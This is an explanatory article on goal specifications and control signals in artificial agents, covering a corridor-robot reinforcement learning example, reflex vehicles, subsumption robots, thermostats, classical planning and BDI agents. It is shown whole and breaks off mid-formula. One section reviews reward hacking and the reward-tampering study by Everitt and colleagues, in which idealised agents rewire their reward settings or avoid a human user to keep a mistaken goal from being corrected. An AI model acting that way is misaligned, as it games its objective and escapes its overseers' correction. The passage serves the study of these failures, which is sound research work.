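# Goal specifications and control signals as representations of motivation in artificial agents

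## What goals and control signals are

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system, such as a chess program or a warehouse robot, that senses its surroundings and chooses actions that change them. An agent's motivation is whatever in its design makes it take one action rather than another, and designers can build it in two forms. A goal specification is a description, which the agent holds or reads, of a state of affairs to bring about or maintain. For example, a passenger gives a driverless taxi a goal specification by typing in an address. A control signal is a quantity that changes what the agent does, either at once or through learning, without describing an outcome to achieve, such as the small steering correction that pulls the taxi back when it drifts across its lane.

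Many working systems use both goals and control signals, but the terminology is somewhat confusing. Engineers usually use "control signal" to mean a controller's output, such as the voltage on a motor. Sutton and Barto (2018) call that output an action in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their standard textbook. A control signal in the motivational sense comes one step earlier, because it influences the choice of action. The word "goal" is even more confusing. *Two Notions of a Goal* (2025) points out that writers on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend) use it both for target states, which an agent's actions aim at, and for success metrics, which measure how well things are going.

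### A robot in a corridor

Most of the remaining vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest score. A small example is enough to define the terms. A robot carrying a parcel starts in cell 3 of a corridor of five cells, numbered from left to right. Cell 1 has a charger, and cell 5 has a parcel drop, where the parcel slides off as soon as the robot arrives. At every step the robot moves one cell left or right. If it pushes against an end wall, it stays where it is.

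The *state* is the situation at a given step, here which cell the robot is in and whether it still has the parcel. The *actions* are left and right. A *policy* is a rule for picking an action in each state, such as "always go right" or "toss a coin". A *reward* is a number the robot receives after each step. Suppose the reward is 1 on the step that delivers the parcel and 0 on every other step, and that the run ends with the delivery.

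The *return* is what the rewards add up to from some moment on. Later rewards usually count for less, and the *discount factor*, a number γ between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$. With γ = 0.9, a robot that goes straight from cell 3 to cell 5 receives rewards of 0 and then 1, so its return is 0.9.

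A *value function* estimates the return to expect from a state, or from a particular action in a state. The estimate also depends on the policy. For a robot that always goes right, cells 1 to 4 have the values 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. For a robot that picks its direction by tossing a coin, cell 3 has a value of only about 0.47, because that robot will probably wander before reaching the drop. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the same textbook, Sutton and Barto describe reward as marking what is good immediately and value as marking what is good in the long run. Moving from cell 3 to cell 4 earns no immediate reward, but it is the best action available in cell 3.

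In the corridor, the discount γ gives a quicker delivery a higher return. Without it, a delivery after two steps and a delivery after two thousand both return 1. A reward of −1 for every step before the delivery would also favour the quicker robot. Sutton and Barto set an exercise with the same problem, in which a maze robot gets 1 for escaping and 0 otherwise, with no discount, and shows no improvement at escaping.

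### The same motive in both forms

To give the robot its motive as a goal specification, the designer stores the sentence "the parcel is in cell 5" in a form that the software can check against a state. To act on this sentence, the robot also needs a model, which predicts what each action leads to, and a procedure that searches for actions whose predicted result fits the description. The model predicts that moving right from cell 3 leads to cell 4, and that moving right again leads to cell 5, where the parcel slides off. This result fits the description, so the robot makes both moves. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes a goal specification's capacity to combine with knowledge of the world as perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour. If the robot learned that a crate blocked cell 4 and that a side passage led round it, the same sentence would produce a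 different route.

A control signal can give the robot the same motive in several ways. The simplest signal is a constant push to the right. A slightly more detailed one assigns a number to each action in each cell, and the robot takes the action with the larger number. In cell 3, these numbers could be the action values, 0.9 for right and 0.729 for left. The designer could also give the robot a reward of 1 after each delivery. The untrained robot chooses its moves by coin toss, and a learning rule makes the moves that led to the reward more likely, until the robot goes right every time.

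No version of the robot receives anything that refers to a parcel, a drop or cell 5. The engineer had a delivery in mind, but someone who read 0.9 and 0.729 from the robot's memory could not tell whether the numbers were for a delivery or an escape from a fire. The robots also behave alike, each going right twice and losing its parcel, but they respond differently when something changes. The usual test for a represented goal is therefore to change the value of an outcome and see whether the behaviour changes accordingly.

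### Acting now and changing later

The push and the action values determine the robot's next move, while the reward changes the robot so that it moves differently later. Sutton and Barto make the same distinction. They call reward "the primary basis for altering the policy" and say that "action choices are made based on value judgments".

The reward of 1 arrives after the robot has moved from cell 4 to cell 5, so it cannot have influenced that move. More generally, *Utility ≠ Reward* (Mikulik, 2019) states that a policy makes each decision independently of the reward signal, and that standard training uses the reward only to improve the policy between actions. One way to tell whether a signal trains a robot or guides its actions is to imagine removing it. A robot that has finished training will keep delivering parcels without reward, but a robot that compares action values has no basis for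 going right on the next step once those values are gone.

A drive is a signal that affects current behaviour. It grows with a need and raises the priority of behaviour that meets the need. In the corridor, a signal that rose as the battery ran down could eventually outweigh the 0.9 for going right and send the robot to the charger. Sutton and Barto give an example of a robot that has both a battery reading and a reward. It collects empty cans in an office and senses whether its battery is high or low. Based on the reading, it searches for cans, waits for someone to bring one, or (if the battery is low) goes home to recharge. It gets a reward of 1 for each can and −3 whenever the battery dies and somebody has to rescue it. The battery reading affects what the robot does next. The −3 comes after the battery has died, so it can only make the robot more likely to head home the next time the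 reading is low.

Many designs link the two jobs in sequence. In an actor-critic system, reward trains a part called the critic to estimate value, and the critic's estimates guide a part called the actor, which picks actions. *Reward Function Design* explains that when such an agent plans several steps ahead, it generally evaluates its plans using the critic's estimate rather than the true reward function. That estimate can track the reward closely throughout training and then diverge from it in a situation that training didn't cover.

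*Two Notions of a Goal* notes that the separation in time is also clearest in an agent whose training has stopped. An agent that keeps learning while in use acts on its current estimates and revises them at the same time.

### Three readings of a reward function

A reward function is the rule that produces the reward. In the corridor it is "1 if the parcel has just arrived in cell 5, otherwise 0". This looks like a goal specification because it refers to both the parcel and the cell, but whether it works as one depends on who or what is using it. According to *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), some texts treat the reward function and the reward signal as identical, while others treat the signal as limited and possibly distorted information about a true reward function that defines the real goals.

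A designer tends to read a reward function as a statement of the goal. The reward hypothesis encourages this reading. As Sutton and Barto present it, the hypothesis holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a number the agent receives. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the common case in which the goal belongs to the designer, who sends a signal reflecting it to a separate learner. Sutton and Barto advise such designers to use reward to specify what they want achieved, not how to achieve it. A chess program rewarded for taking pieces might find a way to take them and still lose the game.

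The same problem can arise in the corridor. Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 0.5 for every arrival in cell 4 to encourage the robot. A direct delivery from cell 3 now returns 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4, while shuttling between cells 3 and 4 forever returns 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.81² + …, or about 2.6. A robot that maximises its return will therefore never deliver the parcel. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy trace such errors, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, to the people who supply the reward, who often mix what they want for its own sake with their beliefs about how to get it.

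It helps to distinguish what the designer wants from what the designer wrote. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses $r^*$ for the designer's preferences and $\hat{r}$ for the proxy that the agent optimises. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written reward function only as evidence of what the designer wants, which the agent should interpret in light of the situations the designer had in mind.

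Sometimes the mismatch is deliberate. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis argue that a designer can get better results from a limited agent by choosing its internal rewards to serve the designer's goals. Their *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* starts from the finding that the best reward for such an agent can differ from the designer's own. For example, the faulty bonus in cell 4 makes a far-sighted robot perform badly but helps one that looks only one step ahead. Under the original reward, the short-sighted robot sees nothing to gain when it is in cell 3. With the bonus, it moves to cell 4 for a reward of 0.5. From there, a step to the right earns 1 and a step to the left earns 0, so it moves right and delivers the parcel.

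A planner applies the reward function to futures it predicts and picks the actions that lead to the best one. In this use the function works as a goal specification, because the agent has the rule and checks predicted states against it. A learner may have no access to the rule and receive only its output, such as a 0 and then a 1.

These uses can lead to different behavior if the wiring is faulty. Suppose a fault delivers a reward of 1, which the designer never intended, for every step the robot spends at the charger. A learner that walks to the charger in cell 1 and keeps pushing against the wall gets a return of 9, ten times the return from a delivery. Once it has found the fault by chance, training will draw it back there. A planner that imagines the same future and scores it by running the rule in its own code gives it a score of 0, and delivers the parcel instead.

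Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish precisely between the reward the designer intends, the implemented reward function, and the reward the agent observes. If $\Theta_t$ denotes the settings of the implemented function at step $t$, an agent that maximises observed reward maximises $\sum_t R(S_t; \Theta_t)$, where the settings at each step determine the reward for the state $S_t$. Such an agent can therefore increase its reward by changing the settings. A planner that judges every future by the function it has now, at step $k$, maximises $\sum_t R(S_t; \Theta_k)$, so a later change to the settings does not by itself increase this total.

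Everitt and colleagues then work out what an ideal agent of each type would do in a toy world of rocks and diamonds. The designer wants diamonds in a goal area. The implemented function wrongly rewards rocks, but a human user corrects it if the agent passes by. The agent can also change the settings itself on certain floor tiles.

- The agent that maximises observed reward flips the settings until rocks and diamonds both pay, and collects both.
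- A planner that uses its current function, and foresees that a correction would change its own later behaviour, keeps away from the user and gathers rocks.
- A planner that uses its current function but plans as if that function will never change neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles. It ends up gathering diamonds.

Giving the rule to a planner therefore removes the incentive to fake the score, but it can create an incentive to protect a mistaken goal from correction. Whether it does depends on a detail of the planning procedure that no one could infer from the reward function.

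### What decides between the forms

A designer who could use either form has several things to ask, and the answers pull in different directions.

- What can each form express? "The parcel is in cell 5" is either true or false. It does not rank a delivery in two steps above one in twenty, or set how much battery the delivery is worth. Numbers handle both easily. But a reward that depends only on the current state and action cannot single out "visit the charger, then deliver" unless the state includes a record of the visit.
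- How fast does it act? Comparing two stored numbers takes the same time in a corridor of any length. A planner that naively tried every sequence of moves would have 4 to check for a two-step trip and 1,048,576 for a twenty-step one.
- How does it adapt when the world changes? If the parcel drop moves to cell 1, a change of one digit in the description turns the planner round at the next step, whereas the trained policy carries parcels to cell 5 until new rewards retrain it. The planner does depend on its model, though, and a closed door that is missing from the model will defeat it. A learner can get by with no model at all.
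- How easily can people read and correct it? Anyone can read the sentence and see that the cell number is wrong. Few people would spot the error in a table of action values, and in a large neural network there may be no table to look at. Against that, a readable sentence is only useful if it is what actually drives the robot.
- How does it fail? An agent with a badly written description may pursue it very competently, and leave the parcel in cell 5 with its contents crushed. A badly chosen signal can produce behaviour that serves no purpose anyone had, like the robot that shuttles between cells 3 and 4 with the parcel still on its back.

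## Steering by reflexes, drives and set points

The simplest control signal for the corridor robot was a constant push to the right. If the strength of the push depends on what the robot senses, the robot can respond to its surroundings without any description of where it should end up. Even very simple machines of this kind can look as if they want something.

### Two sensors and two motors

The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described the best-known examples of steering by reflex in *Vehicles*, a 1984 book of thought experiments. One is a small cart with a light sensor on each side of its front and a motor for each of its two wheels. Wires connect the sensors directly to the motors. When the right wheel runs faster than the left, the cart turns left. *Robustness and plasticity in Drosophila heat avoidance*, which models flies as carts of this kind, gives the rate of turning as the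 difference between the wheel speeds divided by the distance between the wheels.

Shaikh and Rañó (2020), in *Braitenberg Vehicles as Computational Tools for Research in Neuroscience*, describe the effects of two choices about the wires. The wires can be uncrossed, so that each sensor drives the motor on its own side, or crossed. They can also be excitatory, so that more light makes the motor run faster, or inhibitory, so that more light slows it down. Suppose a lamp stands to the left of the cart, so the left sensor reads 0.6 and the right reads 0.4. Suppose also that an excitatory wire sets the motor's speed equal to the reading, and an inhibitory wire sets it to 1 minus the reading.

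| Wiring | Left motor | Right motor | What the cart does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed, excitatory | 0.4 | 0.6 | Turns towards the lamp, speeds up and hits it |
| Uncrossed, excitatory | 0.6 | 0.4 | Turns away and slows down as the light fades |
| Uncrossed, inhibitory | 0.4 | 0.6 | Turns towards the lamp, slows down and stops near it |
| Crossed, inhibitory | 0.6 | 0.4 | Turns away and speeds up as the light fades |

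With crossed excitatory wires, the left sensor's reading of 0.6 goes to the right motor, so the cart turns left. Once the cart faces the lamp, the two readings are equal and it drives straight. If it overshoots, the right sensor gets more light and the cart turns back.

Braitenberg called this cart aggressive and the uncrossed excitatory one a coward, although he knew nothing in the wiring corresponded to either word. His "law of uphill analysis and downhill invention" holds that it is easier to invent a mechanism for a behaviour than to work out the mechanism by watching the behaviour. Someone who only sees the cart ramming lamps will probably assume that its mechanism is more complex than two wires.

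An excitatory cart stands still in the dark. The simulated robots in *Modeling the formation of social conventions from embodied real-time interactions* avoid this by adding a constant forward speed of 0.3 to a mixture of crossed excitatory and uncrossed inhibitory wires:

$$m_{\text{left}} = 0.3 + s_{\text{right}} - s_{\text{left}} \qquad m_{\text{right}} = 0.3 + s_{\text{left}} - s_{\text{right}}$$

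Here $m$ is a motor's speed and $s$ is a sensor's reading. Readings of 0.6 and 0.4 give motor speeds of 0.1 and 0.5, which produce a sharp left turn. If the readings are equal, both motors run at 0.3.

Reversing the effect of a connection between a sensor and a wheel can make a robot attack instead of flee. In *Go Big or Go Home* (2026), a light acts as a predator to a group of small simulated robots. When a robot detects the light on one side, its controller can slow the opposite wheel, which turns the robot away, or speed it up, which sends the robot at the light.

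Shaikh and Rañó also review experiments that used such wiring to test ideas about animals. One robot with a model of a gecko's ears and crossed excitatory connections drove to the source of a sound without planning a route. A simulated bat avoided obstacles by steering towards whichever side returned the weaker echoes, without a three-dimensional model of its surroundings. These results show that the wiring is enough for these tasks, but not that geckos or bats have it.

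### Adding a drive

The basic carts respond only to the current stimulus, so nothing makes them stop to rest. Franks, Vondriska and colleagues (2025), in *Observation and simulation of chemically mediated searches in marine zooplankton*, found that this made them a poor model of a parasitic isopod, a crustacean a few millimetres long that finds its host fish by smell. The isopods they filmed moved for 3.81 seconds at a time on average and then rested for 2.06 seconds.

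Franks and colleagues gave their simulated vehicle an energy reserve that movement uses up. When the reserve falls below a threshold, the vehicle stops for a random time, recharges, and sets off in a direction that varies randomly around its previous one. Low energy acts as a drive that eventually gives resting priority over searching. This drive only switches movement off and on, whereas in some other designs a drive can create a goal.

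The model's paths look much like the filmed ones, though this is fairly weak evidence for the mechanism. Franks and colleagues drew the resting times from a distribution that matches the average in their films, and they could not reconstruct how the smell had spread through the tank.

### Layers that override each other

A robot with several reflexes needs a way to settle conflicts between them. The robots that mob a light representing a predator also avoid obstacles, including one another, so their programmers made the mobbing response stronger than the avoidance response. *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) turned this kind of priority into a general method, the subsumption architecture.

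Most mobile robots of the time passed information in stages from sensing to mapping to planning to movement, and every stage had to work before the robot could do anything. Brooks instead built a complete control system for one simple behaviour, tested it thoroughly and left it unchanged. He then added layers that could interfere with it.

Level 0 keeps the robot from touching things. It treats every object that the robot's twelve sonars detect as a force pushing the robot away, and adds up the forces. If the total is large enough, the robot turns and moves off. A separate module halts the robot when something is directly ahead.

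Level 1 makes the robot wander. About every ten seconds, it picks a new heading, combines it with the forces from level 0, and sends the result to the motors in place of level 0's command. Brooks calls this suppression. It lasts for a fixed time after each message, while level 0 continues computing its own commands. If level 1 stops sending messages, level 0's commands reach the motors again, so the robot stops wandering but still avoids collisions.

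With level 0 alone, the robot found a large empty space and stayed there until somebody approached. Two people could herd it through doorways. With level 1 added, it left the empty space after a few seconds. Neither level contains a description of an open space or a destination.

Level 2, by contrast, looks for a distant place that seems reachable and passes a module called Pathplan an angle to turn and a distance to travel, which Brooks calls a goal specification. Pathplan's headings then suppress the random ones from level 1. The first subsumption robot therefore stored a goal, but only in one layer, and the layers below worked without it.

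Brooks's first argument against a central representation is that sensor readings are noisy and often disagree, so a robot with a single model of the world has to reconcile them before it can act. In a layered robot, each behaviour can use the readings that suit it. The robot also doesn't have to decide early which goal to pursue, because several layers can work on their own goals at once and suppression determines which command reaches the motors. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) went further and described robots made of parallel "activity producers", each connected directly to the world, with little passing between them. Brooks's slogan was that the world is its own best model, meaning that a robot has less need to store information it can sense again.

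In *Natural Intelligence for Autonomous Agents*, Balkenius (1994) accepts that a robot can move towards a goal it does not explicitly represent, but he disagrees with Brooks about control. As behaviours multiply, they interfere with each other more often, and one part of an agent cannot look for food while another dances. Balkenius concludes that something has to switch whole groups of behaviours on and off. He allows that this selector could itself emerge from behaviours inhibiting each other, so the disagreement is narrower than it first appears.

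### A thermostat in numbers

A set point is the level at which a control system tries to hold a measured quantity. Suppose a thermostat has a set point of 20 degrees and its thermometer reads 17. The error, which is the set point minus the reading, is 3. If the heater gives 500 watts for every degree of error, its output is

$$P = 500 \times (20 - 17) = 1500 \text{ watts}.$$

As the room warms to 19 degrees, the error falls to 1 and the output to 500 watts.

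The set point describes a state, such as a room at 20 degrees, so anyone who reads the dial knows what the system is for. The error, which is the difference between the set point and the reading, is a control signal. Like the corridor robot's action values, it does not show what the system is for, since the error is 3 both when this room is at 17 degrees and when a greenhouse with a set point of 8 is at 5. The heater needs only the error, and the set point has no effect until the thermostat compares it with a reading.

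The signal may also produce a different state from the one the set point describes. Suppose it is 9 degrees outside and the room loses 50 watts for every degree it is warmer than outside. At 19 degrees the room loses 500 watts, which is exactly what the heater supplies, so the temperature stays there. It cannot settle at 20, because the error would be 0 and the heater would be off. Engineers usually deal with this by adding a second term to the output, which keeps growing as long as any error remains.

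A set point can also be part of a vehicle's wiring. In the equations that Franks and colleagues started from, the speed depends on a constant minus the strength of the smell. The constant is the set point, like the 20 on the dial. The vehicle moves forward where the smell is weaker than the constant, backs away where it is stronger, and stops where the two are equal. In one simulation, the smell peaked at 1.2 and the constant was 1, so the vehicle stopped short of the source. Franks and colleagues then made the speed depend on how steeply the smell changed, so that the vehicle no longer needed a target strength.

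### When a state represents a goal

If a constant in an equation can be a set point, it is not obvious which internal states represent goals and which merely cause behaviour. In *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, Ward (2026) addresses this problem for what she calls directive states, which shape what a system does, as opposed to descriptive states, such as perceptions, which carry information about the world. According to the philosopher Butlin, descriptive content can be true or false, while directive content specifies what the part of the system that uses it should do, and can be satisfied or unsatisfied. The philosopher Millikan's example of directive content is a blueprint that specifies where a builder should raise a wall, though she also argues that a single state can have both kinds of content.

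A state can shape behaviour without having any content. The heart's contractions distribute oxygen and nutrients, but the philosopher Carolyn Price pointed out that it would be strange to say the heart tells the blood to do so. Similarly, a motor neuron in the spinal cord makes a muscle contract when it fires, and Ward sees no reason to add that the firing represents a command. She calls a state like this, which reliably causes one specific behaviour, a trigger.

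Her test is that a directive state is a representation if and only if it can help bring about its outcome through different behaviours. Her main example is a state in the premotor cortex, a brain region involved in preparing movements, that causes a monkey to grasp an object. The same state leads to different arm and finger movements depending on where the hand starts and how slippery the object is. These movements have the grasp in common, so saying that the state represents grasping helps explain how the monkey succeeds in such varied conditions. The motor neuron, by contrast, can make the muscle contract in only one way, and an ordinary causal account covers it completely.

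To pass the test, the state only has to be able to work through different behaviours. If a monkey always grasped in the same way but would use other fingers after an injury, the state would still qualify. The state's contribution must also be specific, so that small changes in the state make small changes in the outcome. Parts of the cerebellum keep the body balanced during a throw, but they don't represent throwing, because they contribute to nearly every other movement too.

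Price has a similar account, which Ward thinks can be read in more than one way. On one reading, a system represents goals if the same movement serves different functions on different occasions. People raise an arm to greet a friend or to shield their eyes, so explaining the movement requires knowing which goal it served. Ward rejects this reading because a bacterium whips its flagellum to escape danger, find food and reach light, and so would count as representing goals however simple its internal workings were. Another reading adds that different internal states must cause the movement on those occasions. This excludes the bacterium, but it also excludes an animal's homing system whose only function is to return the animal to its birthplace. Ward thinks such a system could represent its destination if one state in it produced swimming in water and flying in air.

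Ward answers three objections:

- Almost any state passes if behaviours are divided finely enough. The heart can beat 80 or 90 times a minute, and someone could call these two behaviours. Ward suggests that the purpose of the explanation might decide what counts as different, but then a state would be a representation only relative to a purpose. Alternatively, the part of the system that uses the state might have to treat the behaviours as different, which risks circularity. She leaves both replies unfinished, and this seems to be the weakest point of the test.
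- Several philosophers, including Butlin, hold that a signal is more directive the more tightly it is tied to one action, which sounds like the opposite view. Ward replies that they assume the signal is a representation and ask what kind it is. As a test of whether something is a representation at all, tight coupling would let the heart back in.
- The test would rule out many of the motor commands and goals that neuroscientists say the brain represents. Ward accepts this, and argues that scientists use the word "represent" too freely.

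### Testing the cart and the thermostat

Ward does not apply her test to Braitenberg's carts or to thermostats, so the verdicts here extend her argument. In the cart with crossed excitatory wires, the signal from the left sensor only speeds up the right motor, so it is a trigger. The wiring as a whole is harder to classify, because it brings the cart to the lamp by left turns from some positions and right turns from others. But the wiring is the fixed route by which signals have their effects, whereas Ward's examples are states that can come and go, such as an intention or the premotor state. If the wiring counted as a representation, nearly every device that corrects its own course would have one too. It is therefore better to say that the cart reliably reaches lamps without representing a goal.

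The thermostat's error is a trigger too, since an error of 3 always produces 1500 watts. The set point is harder to classify. If it controls only a heater, it can affect the room only by giving more or less heat, much as the heart can only beat faster or slower. Ward's closest example is the Watt governor, whose spinning arms regulate a steam engine by moving a valve. She denies that the angle of the arms represents the valve's opening, because the arms can move the valve in only one way. By the same reasoning, a set point that controls only a heater is not a representation.

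Suppose an installer connects the same dial to an air conditioner and a motorised window. At 17 degrees the system heats the room. At 23 it cools the room, or opens the window if the air outside is cool enough. The stored 20 can now bring about one outcome through different behaviours, and changing it to 21 changes the outcome by a degree, so it meets Ward's standard for representing a goal. This is slightly awkward, because the number is the same as before the installation. It was already a goal specification in the sense that it described a state to maintain, but whether it also represents a goal depends on what the rest of the system can do with it.

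Brooks's layered robot contains both kinds of state. Level 0's total force is a trigger, because it always sends the robot away from whatever is near. Pathplan's angle and distance pass the test, because when people walked in front of the robot, it went around them and still reached the place it had chosen.

### What reactive control gains and loses

Reactive control, in which current sensor readings largely determine the next action, is fast and needs little computation. Each module in Brooks's robot needed at most sixteen internal states. The robot ran for several hours without hitting anything, although the people acting as moving obstacles deliberately walked slowly.

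Steering by reflex also avoids the work of building a model, which is a bigger advantage in some settings than others. Shaikh and Rañó compare methods for finding the source of a smell. Following the gradient takes little computation and is easy to program, but it works fairly poorly in realistic conditions, where the smell arrives in patches. Methods that maintain a map of where the source might be do well if their model of the air is accurate, but such a model is difficult to build. Shaikh and Rañó recommend engineered methods to anyone who only wants to find the source, and Braitenberg vehicles to those who want to understand how animals do it.

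Sequences are difficult for a reactive robot because it has to track which step it has reached. Sometimes it can sense this from its body or surroundings instead of storing it. Herbert, a later robot from Brooks's laboratory, collected drink cans and brought them back to where it had started, though it kept no information for longer than three seconds. Its navigation rules depended on how far apart its fingers were, so it made different turns when it was holding a can than when its hand was empty. The corridor robot could use its battery in the same way, heading for the charger until the battery was full and then for the parcel drop.

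An agent steered by reflexes, drives or set points usually has to be rewired to pursue a new kind of goal, whereas a planner needs only a new goal description. A thermostat can be set to a different temperature, but no setting will make it control humidity. A cart that approaches lamps needs another pair of sensors before it can approach sounds.

Detours that begin by leading away from the target are a problem. Brooks's robot could get round a person or squeeze between two obstacles, but errors in its sonar readings sometimes gave it a goal on the far side of a wall. It then drove towards the wall and stopped where the pull of the goal and the push of the wall nearly cancelled out. After a few seconds, another module detected that the robot was idle and started a search for a different corridor. The robot then moved again, but it had given up the original goal. It could not work out that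 the way to the other side of the wall might be through a door behind it.

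## Acting towards a described state

An agent can find the kind of detour that Brooks's robot could not find if it has a description of the state it should reach and can predict the results of its actions. Some such agents reason with a description that a programmer has written in symbols. Others take the goal as an extra input to a neural network, which learns from experience which actions to take for each goal.

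### Planning with facts and actions

Shakey, a wheeled robot built at the Stanford Research Institute, pushed objects around and unblocked doors. It chose its actions with a program called STRIPS, which dates from 1971. A simplified version of the STRIPS notation is still a common way to write problems in classical planning, the basic form of automated planning. *Introduction to AI Planning* (Aiello and Georgievski, 2024) defines a classical planning problem as having four parts: a set of facts that can each be true or false, a set of actions, a starting state and a goal condition. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before the agent can take it. Each action also lists the facts it makes true and, separately, the facts it makes false.

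The corridor robot fits this format with one change. Instead of sliding off at the drop, the parcel stays on the robot until the robot puts it down, which it can do in any cell.

| Action | Preconditions | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move right from cell 3 | Robot in cell 3 | Robot in cell 4 | Robot in cell 3 |
| Move left from cell 3 | Robot in cell 3 | Robot in cell 2 | Robot in cell 3 |
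| Put down in cell 5 | Robot in cell 5, robot has parcel | Parcel in cell 5 | Robot has parcel |

The actions for the other cells follow the same pattern, which makes 13 in all. The starting state is "robot in cell 3, robot has parcel", and the goal condition is "parcel in cell 5".

A forward search begins at the starting state and checks whether that state satisfies the goal. If it does not, the planner lists the actions whose preconditions hold, applies one by updating the facts, and checks again. A breadth-first version tries every plan of one action, then every plan of two, and so on. The robot in cell 3 can move left, move right or put the parcel down. After two rounds the planner has reached ten different states, counting the start, and none has the parcel in cell 5. In the third round it finds one that does and returns the plan "right, right, put down".

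Suppose the drop moves to cell 2. The engineer changes the goal condition to "parcel in cell 2" and leaves the 13 actions, the starting state and the search procedure as they were. The search now returns "left, put down". The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which most planning software reads, also separates the goal from the actions. *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* (2025) explains that a PDDL domain definition contains the kinds of facts and the actions, while a separate problem definition contains the objects, the starting state and the goal. A warehouse could therefore keep one domain definition and write a new goal for each order.

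The search also allows detours, since not every step has to bring the robot nearer to the target. If the domain includes a door behind the robot, the search will include routes through it.

### What the goal condition leaves open

A plan either satisfies the goal condition or does not, so the condition does not rank the direct route above a detour along the corridor. Breadth-first search returns the direct route only because it tries shorter plans first.

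A goal condition does not rank its parts by priority. Suppose an engineer gives a delivery robot the goal "parcel in cell 5 and battery full" on a day when the charger is broken. No sequence of actions satisfies both parts, so a classical planner reports failure, even though the robot could have delivered the parcel. According to Aiello and Georgievski, later planners added preferences, among other features, to deal with such cases.

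The most serious problem may be what the goal condition omits, since it describes only part of a state. *Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space* (2021) states that the facts a condition does not mention may be true or false. The plan for cell 5 leaves the robot standing on the drop, where it blocks the next delivery. The engineer can fix this by adding "robot in cell 4" to the goal, and the planner will add a move to the left. This fix works only for properties that the domain has facts for. The corridor domain has no fact for which way up the parcel is, so no goal condition can mention it and the planner cannot predict it.

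Search can also take a lot of computation. The corridor problem has only 30 states, 5 with the parcel on the robot and 25 with the parcel on the floor, but each additional yes-or-no fact can double the number. Aiello and Georgievski give the example of a transport company with 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations, where there are 45 million ways to load a container onto a truck. Deciding whether a classical planning problem has a solution is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. No known method solves all classical planning problems quickly.

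Typical problems can be much easier than this worst case. According to *Answer Set Planning* (2022), researchers realised early on that systematic search would be too slow for practical use and turned to heuristics. A heuristic is a rough estimate of how far a state is from the goal, such as the number of cells between the parcel and the drop. The planner explores the states with the lowest estimates first.

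### Keeping a goal while acting

Classical planning assumes that only the agent's actions change the world. In a real corridor, people move crates and pick up robots, so an agent has to decide while acting whether to keep its goal, change its plan or give up.

Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents separate what they believe, what they would like to bring about, and what they have committed to. The agent updates its beliefs with new information, uses them to generate options, and filters those options to select its intentions. It then acts on its intentions without reconsidering every option at every step. Bratman, Israel and Pollack described the first system of this kind in 1988.

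De Boer, Hindriks and colleagues, in *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, distinguish "goals-to-do", which are sequences of actions, from "goals-to-be", which describe a state to reach. They point out that early agent programming languages such as AgentSpeak and 3APL had only goals-to-do. An agent with only goals-to-do can fail when something disrupts its plan. Suppose the corridor robot stores "right, right, put down", makes its first move, and then somebody carries it back to cell 1. It makes the second move and puts the parcel down in cell 2, because it has not stored where the parcel should end up.

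De Boer and colleagues designed the language GOAL to store goals-to-be. A GOAL agent has one database of beliefs and another of goals, both written in the same logical language. The programmer also supplies rules that permit an action under certain conditions. For example, a rule for the corridor might let the agent move right if it has the goal "parcel in cell 5" and believes that it has the parcel and is in a lower-numbered cell. If somebody carries this robot back to cell 1, the rule applies again and the robot sets off.

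One example is an agent that buys two philosophy books from a website. Its four rules cover going to the shop, searching for a book, putting it in the cart and paying. The rules do not specify which book comes first or whether the agent pays for both together. The programmer has already decided which actions help with which goals, whereas a planner would work out the steps from their effects. A new kind of goal may therefore need new rules.

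By default, a GOAL agent drops a goal if and only if it believes that the goal has been achieved. De Boer and colleagues call this *blind commitment*. It keeps the agent from giving up too early, unless the agent's beliefs are wrong. For example, if a faulty sensor leads the agent to believe that a parcel has arrived, it stops trying to deliver it. The agent also keeps goals it can't achieve, such as delivering a parcel that has fallen down a lift shaft, forever unless the programmer has written a rule for dropping them.

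The language also forbids an agent to have a goal that it believes is already true. This works for deliveries but not for a goal such as "keep the battery above 20 per cent". The agent would drop that goal as soon as it was met and need another rule to adopt it again when the battery ran low. A thermostat's set point, by contrast, stays in force while the room is at the right temperature.

A GOAL agent can have goals that conflict, such as being at home and being at the cinema. The language requires each goal to be possible on its own but does not combine them into a single impossible goal, so the agent can achieve them one after the other. The goal database does not record which goal matters more or which should come first, so a programmer who cares about that has to write it into the rules.

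### Goals as inputs to a learned policy

Planners and GOAL agents depend on people to write down what the actions do or when to use them. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the agent learns this from experience. Its policy takes the current state and a goal as inputs and produces an action. One network can therefore learn to reach every cell in the corridor, and after training an engineer can send the robot to cell 2 instead of cell 5 by changing the goal input.

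*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) associates each goal with a test that a state either passes or fails. For a robot arm that moves a box, the goal is a position, and the test is whether the box is within a small distance of it. The reward is −1 while the state fails the test and 0 when it passes, so the designer needs only one rule to generate rewards for every goal. During training, the goal description produces a control signal, and afterwards the policy takes the description directly as input.

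Suppose the corridor robot gets −1 for every cell that is not the goal, and the discount factor is 0.9. If it starts in cell 3 and the goal is cell 5, it gets −1 for cell 3 and a discounted −0.9 for cell 4, and nothing more once it arrives. The start is therefore worth −1.9. For a goal $d$ steps away, the best achievable value is

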